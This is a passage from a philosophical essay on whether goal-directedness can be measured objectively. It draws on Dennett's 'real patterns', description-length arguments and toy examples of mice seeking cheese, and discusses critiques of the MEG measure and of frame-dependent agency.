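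Suppose describing the bars takes 20 bits (an invented figure). If one dot in a hundred is wrong, the description and its corrections take about 100 bits. If a quarter are wrong, they take about 755, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half are wrong, they take about 925, and the bars are no longer a real pattern in any useful sense.

The pattern can exist even if an observer doesn't notice it. If we write the same dots as a string of hexadecimal digits (which use 16 symbols instead of ten), we can no longer see the bars, although a short program could recover them. Similarly, expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard.

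Dennett also uses the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the future perfectly, as the Martians can. In principle, an arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. Somebody who recognised it as a chess player could guess its next move without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

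The reply answers the claim that goals exist only for observers who are bad at physics. The short description exists whether or not the Martians need it, and it is as short for them as it is for us. Of the standards for a good explanation, only the effort of working out its predictions depends on who does the calculating. If we judge explanations by accuracy and length alone, the Martians must get the same scores as we do. If we also count computing time, the scores depend on the computer, so we have to specify which one we mean.

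But Dennett's test for a real pattern is easy to pass. It only requires a description shorter than sending the picture dot by dot, which takes one bit per dot, the same as treating each dot as a coin toss. Passing the test therefore shows only that a goal explains behaviour better than chance. The thermostat's goal passes, and so does the rule about its switch. The comparative definition also requires the goal to explain the behaviour better than the rule does, which passing Dennett's test doesn't establish.

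How best to explain a Game of Life pattern that plays chess also depends on which record of its behaviour the observer chooses to explain. The rule and the starting position together describe everything that will happen on the grid, but the starting position alone takes about ten trillion bits. "It plays good chess" is a far shorter explanation of the moves, but it cannot replace the full description if the observer wants to explain every cell.

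### When two patterns fit

Dennett accepts that the same data can contain different patterns. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that makes fewer. Both can get rich. Brown may say that what Jones calls noise is really pattern, and Jones may answer that his rule takes much less work.

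Counting bits can settle some of these disputes. Suppose Jones's rule takes 20 bits to state and gets a quarter of 900 dots wrong, while Brown's gets one in 20 wrong. Correcting the errors takes about 735 bits for Jones's rule and 264 for Brown's. Brown's rule and corrections together are therefore shorter than Jones's unless Brown's rule takes more than about 490 bits to state. If it takes about 490 bits, the two totals are equal, though the rules still disagree about many individual dots.

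The same could happen with goals and beliefs. Two people might interpret Ella differently, make different predictions about what she will order for dinner, and be right equally often over the years. Dennett thinks there might be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs, and that the choice between the two patterns would be up to the observer. He adds that some interpretations are still better than others. Astrologers also see patterns in events, for example, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

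Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support this account of reality, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. The philosopher James McAllister has raised a similar question about how to tell which of the many patterns in scientific data is evidence of a phenomenon.

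Dennett does offer one link between patterns and causes. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. A pattern that correctly predicts the results of such changes is more than a convenient summary of the past. Testing these predictions helps to exclude accidental patterns, but it gives no reason to prefer one of two interpretations of Ella that pass equally well.

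### The language

The length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Suppose it takes 6 bits to say that a mouse wants cheese in one language, and 36 bits in another that has no word for cheese. Explaining the mouse's choices as chance takes one bit per choice in either language. After 20 perfect choices, the goal is therefore the shorter explanation in the first language but not in the second. After 100, it is shorter in both.

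If a program of $c$ bits can translate either of two languages into the other, switching languages changes the length of any explanation by at most $c$ bits, and changes one explanation's lead over another by at most $2c$. A lead that grows with every observation will eventually exceed $2c$, so the choice of language matters mainly when we have few observations.

However, some leads never grow. In the open corridor, "it wants to reach the cheese" and "it turns towards the smell of cheese" always predict the same turns, so whichever is shorter in our language stays ahead. A goal's lead over the set of all programs also has a fixed limit.

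Somebody could choose a language with a one-bit name for whatever the mouse happened to do, but the trick depends on choosing the language after watching the mouse, because a language can have short names for only a few behaviours. Dennett deals with a version of this trick in which we give each picture a proper name and send only the name. But a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names about 900 bits long.

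Orseau and colleagues call the question of whether something is an agent "observer-relative". They say the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. They calculate the answer for an artificial reasoner, and suggest that its initial weights could reflect its computing limits and background knowledge. Two reasoners with different weights may disagree until enough evidence accumulates on one side.

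### The variables

The choice of what to measure can matter more, and observing for longer doesn't correct for it. A deterministic policy always gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If a model answers one prompt with 100 tokens, always picking the most probable of 50,000, its MEG for producing exactly that text is $100 \ln 50{,}000$, or about 1,080 nats, whether the text is a valid proof or gibberish.

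The opposite mistake is to leave out what the system cares about. Suppose a mouse always goes to the warmer branch of the corridor, and separate coin tosses decide which branch is warm and where the cheese is. The mouse scores 0 for cheese and 0 for being on the left or right. It scores the full 0.69 for warmth, but only an observer who measures temperature would find this.

When a system follows instructions, we have to include the instruction among the variables. If a mouse has learned to go left on a high note and right on a low one, and the notes are random, it ends up on each side half the time. No goal about its position alone predicts its turns, but a goal that also includes the note predicts all of them.

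The score also depends on how finely we measure. If one branch always has one gram of cheese and the other has two, a mouse that always takes the larger piece scores 0.69 when we measure how much cheese it gets. If we record only whether it gets any, every policy does equally well and the score is 0. A low score may therefore mean only that we measured the wrong things.

### The grain of the goal

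Even if we agree to measure goal-directedness toward cheese, the goal can be stated in several ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It also asks whether the mouse would run after a replacement, whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later, and which part it would choose if we separated out the proteins. We can add a condition to any goal described by a list of conditions, then ask whether the mouse has the original goal or the one with the extra condition. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can't generally answer this without precise definitions of the goals, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

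Several of their questions describe experiments, though. Suppose we want to know whether a mouse is seeking cheese or relief from hunger. If the mouse is always hungry and always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69 for either goal. Now suppose we feed it before half the runs, and it still always goes to the cheese when hungry but picks a branch at random when full. It then scores 0.35 for relieving hunger but only 0.13 for getting cheese, because it reaches the cheese in only three runs out of four.

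Penalising longer goal descriptions also helps. "It wants the piece of cheese that we cut on Tuesday" takes more bits than "it wants cheese", and the extra bits don't shorten the description of the mouse's behaviour unless the mouse treats Tuesday's cheese differently. MEG has no such penalty, so a narrower goal could score higher than the true reward in CliffWorld.

Some goals will predict the same behaviour in every test we can carry out, so we can't say exactly which of them the mouse has. But if their descriptions are about equally long, which one we use makes little difference to the mouse's degree of goal-directedness.

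### Where the system ends

Orseau and colleagues assume that we have already identified the system we are watching. The mouse with the blocked nose scored 0.19 or 0.69 depending on whether we described its situation by where the cheese was or by what the mouse smelled, even though a mouse seems easy to identify. We could see this as a choice about where the mouse ends and its surroundings begin. The mouse makes mistakes if its nose is part of it, but acts perfectly on bad information if its nose is part of the surroundings.

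*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random number generator, or around only the network's last few layers. Which policy counts as best for the program can depend on where we draw that boundary.

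Other agents make goal-directedness even harder to model. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see the other's decisions, and they decide at the same time. If they are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to think. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they require assumptions about how the mice reason, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

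Part of the difficulty comes from the example's setup. If each mouse responds to the other's decision at the same moment, the dependence between their decisions is circular. If each mouse instead sees only what the other did a moment earlier, the circularity disappears. We can also measure one mouse at a time by treating the other as part of its surroundings, with a fixed policy.

A mouse's score can depend on the other mouse it is paired with. Suppose both branches have cheese, but two mice in the same branch fight and get nothing. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese when the other mouse always goes left. If the other mouse chooses its branch by tossing a coin, the first mouse gets cheese half the time whatever it does, so it scores 0. The score therefore depends on the mouse's surroundings but not on the observer, since everyone who measures either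 pair will get the same scores.

The score also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the second mouse waits to see where the first one goes and always takes the other branch, the first scores 0, because it gets cheese either way, and the second scores 0.69. If we treat the two mice as a single system whose goal is for both to be fed, that system also scores 0.69, although the first mouse contributes nothing to that score.

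### Frames

Abel and colleagues turn such examples into a general claim, that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*. They start from a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice:

- The boundary can go in several places.
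- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model.
- Any system has some goal if we place no restrictions on goals. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- A mouse that turns towards a smell adapts if any change in its movements counts as adapting. It doesn't adapt if we ask for a change in the rule it follows.

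A frame is a set of four such choices. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that it depends on the frame too. They describe the argument as philosophical and don't offer a formal proof.

The examples show that we can't measure agency without making choices, but Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept. Two boundaries can both be plausible without every boundary being plausible. Every frame that anybody would seriously propose may well count the mouse that digs, climbs and wades to reach cheese as an agent, and exclude the rock. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be the criterion. The comparative definition already judges goals this way. Supposing that the rock wants to convince us that it is a rock predicts nothing that we didn't know, so including that goal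 doesn't improve a frame.

### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. We can set out their main argument in five steps:

1. A behavioural measure reports how well a formal model of goals and agents fits a system.
2. The system doesn't determine which model to use. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each of them predicts successfully in its own context.
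3. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because different internal states can serve the same goal and a goal depends partly on the surroundings.
4. To claim that the measure tracks a goal in the system itself, we would have to assume that goals exist apart from successful interpretation. The measures rest on Dennett's approach, which doesn't assume this.
5. So the measure reveals only a relation between the system and the framework we use to model it.

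The first step is correct, and the examples with noses and thermometers support the second. The third is more doubtful, since inner evidence can at least rule out some goals. The fourth depends on how we read Dennett. He thinks goals and beliefs are just patterns, but he also thinks the patterns exist whether or not anyone has found them.

Even if we grant all five steps, a quantity can be relative to a choice and still have a definite value, independent of anyone's opinion, once we make the choice. Someone who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Likewise, once we specify the goal, the variables, the boundary and the environment, a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five has a MEG of 0.19 nats.

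The comparison with speed is limited, because we can convert a speed from one frame to another by adding the speed of the train, but we can't work out a mouse's score for warmth from its score for cheese. Dennett makes a related point about Donald Davidson, who compared different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Unlike a change of temperature scale, a change of interpretation may change what we predict, such as what Ella will have for dinner tomorrow.

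Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that "How goal-directed is this system?" has no answer until we specify details such as which variables to measure. Anyone who wanted a low score could get one by measuring very few variables. This is a good reason to report the choices along with the score and to check whether the verdict holds under other reasonable choices, but not to think that the score depends on who calculates it.

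Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this position themselves. They are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They propose simulating several agents in a realistic environment and watching for features such as persistence, without attributing mental states. This could reveal behaviour that a small grid would never produce. But to see that an agent is persisting, we have to say what it is persisting in, which again requires choosing variables and a grain.

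### The phenomenon and its explanation

One could also object that the definition begins in the wrong place. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that we should first describe goal-directedness and only then ask what explains it. They criticise definitions that build in a mechanism, such as states resembling beliefs and desires, or a genetic programme. Rajcic and Søgaard cite them to support the broader claim that goal-directedness exists independently of its usefulness in explanation.

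Hill and colleagues give two reasons. First, we can't judge whether an explanation succeeds if we haven't established what needs explaining. Second, a definition that requires a particular mechanism may settle by philosophy a question that biologists should answer by experiment. Birds might build nests by following a few simple rules, or they might rely on memory and learning. A genetic programme directs birdsong in some species, while birds of other species learn their songs. If only genetically programmed behaviour could be goal-directed, we would have to exclude the learned songs before anyone had studied them.

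The best answer is that the comparative definition uses "explains" in a narrower sense, in which a goal explains behaviour if it allows a short, accurate description of what the system does, whatever mechanism produces it. Dennett shows how one pattern can arise in two ways. A program can print black bars and then add noise, or it can start with blurred bands of dots and sharpen their edges by repeatedly changing each dot to match the majority of its neighbours. We can describe both pictures as bars and still ask how each was made. Similarly, we can find that a goal gives the best short description of a bird's behaviour and then investigate whether genes, learning or planning produces that behaviour.

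Whether a system is goal-directed doesn't depend on whether anyone uses goals to explain its behaviour. Similarly, if we define a compressible file as one that some program could shorten, a file can be compressible even if nobody ever compresses it.

This answers the charge of confusing two things, but some disagreement remains because biologists' discoveries can still change the verdict. If a few simple rules turned out to explain everything birds do with their nests, including how they repair damage, the goal would no longer be the better explanation. Hill and colleagues would probably still call the building goal-directed, since it can go wrong along the way and leads to a nest that can protect eggs.

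Blood clotting, one of their main examples, makes the difference clearer. They regard it as goal-directed because it has to happen at the right time and place, and can fail to. A clot that forms when it shouldn't can block an artery, and a failure to clot can lead to fatal bleeding. But platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids rather than to the injury itself. The sequence is repeated along the protein collagen, which an injury exposes. If platelets met that sequence without a wound, we would expect them to start a clot anyway. The rule about amino acids predicts this and the goal of stopping blood loss doesn't, so on the comparative definition this first step of clotting is no more goal-directed than a thermostat.
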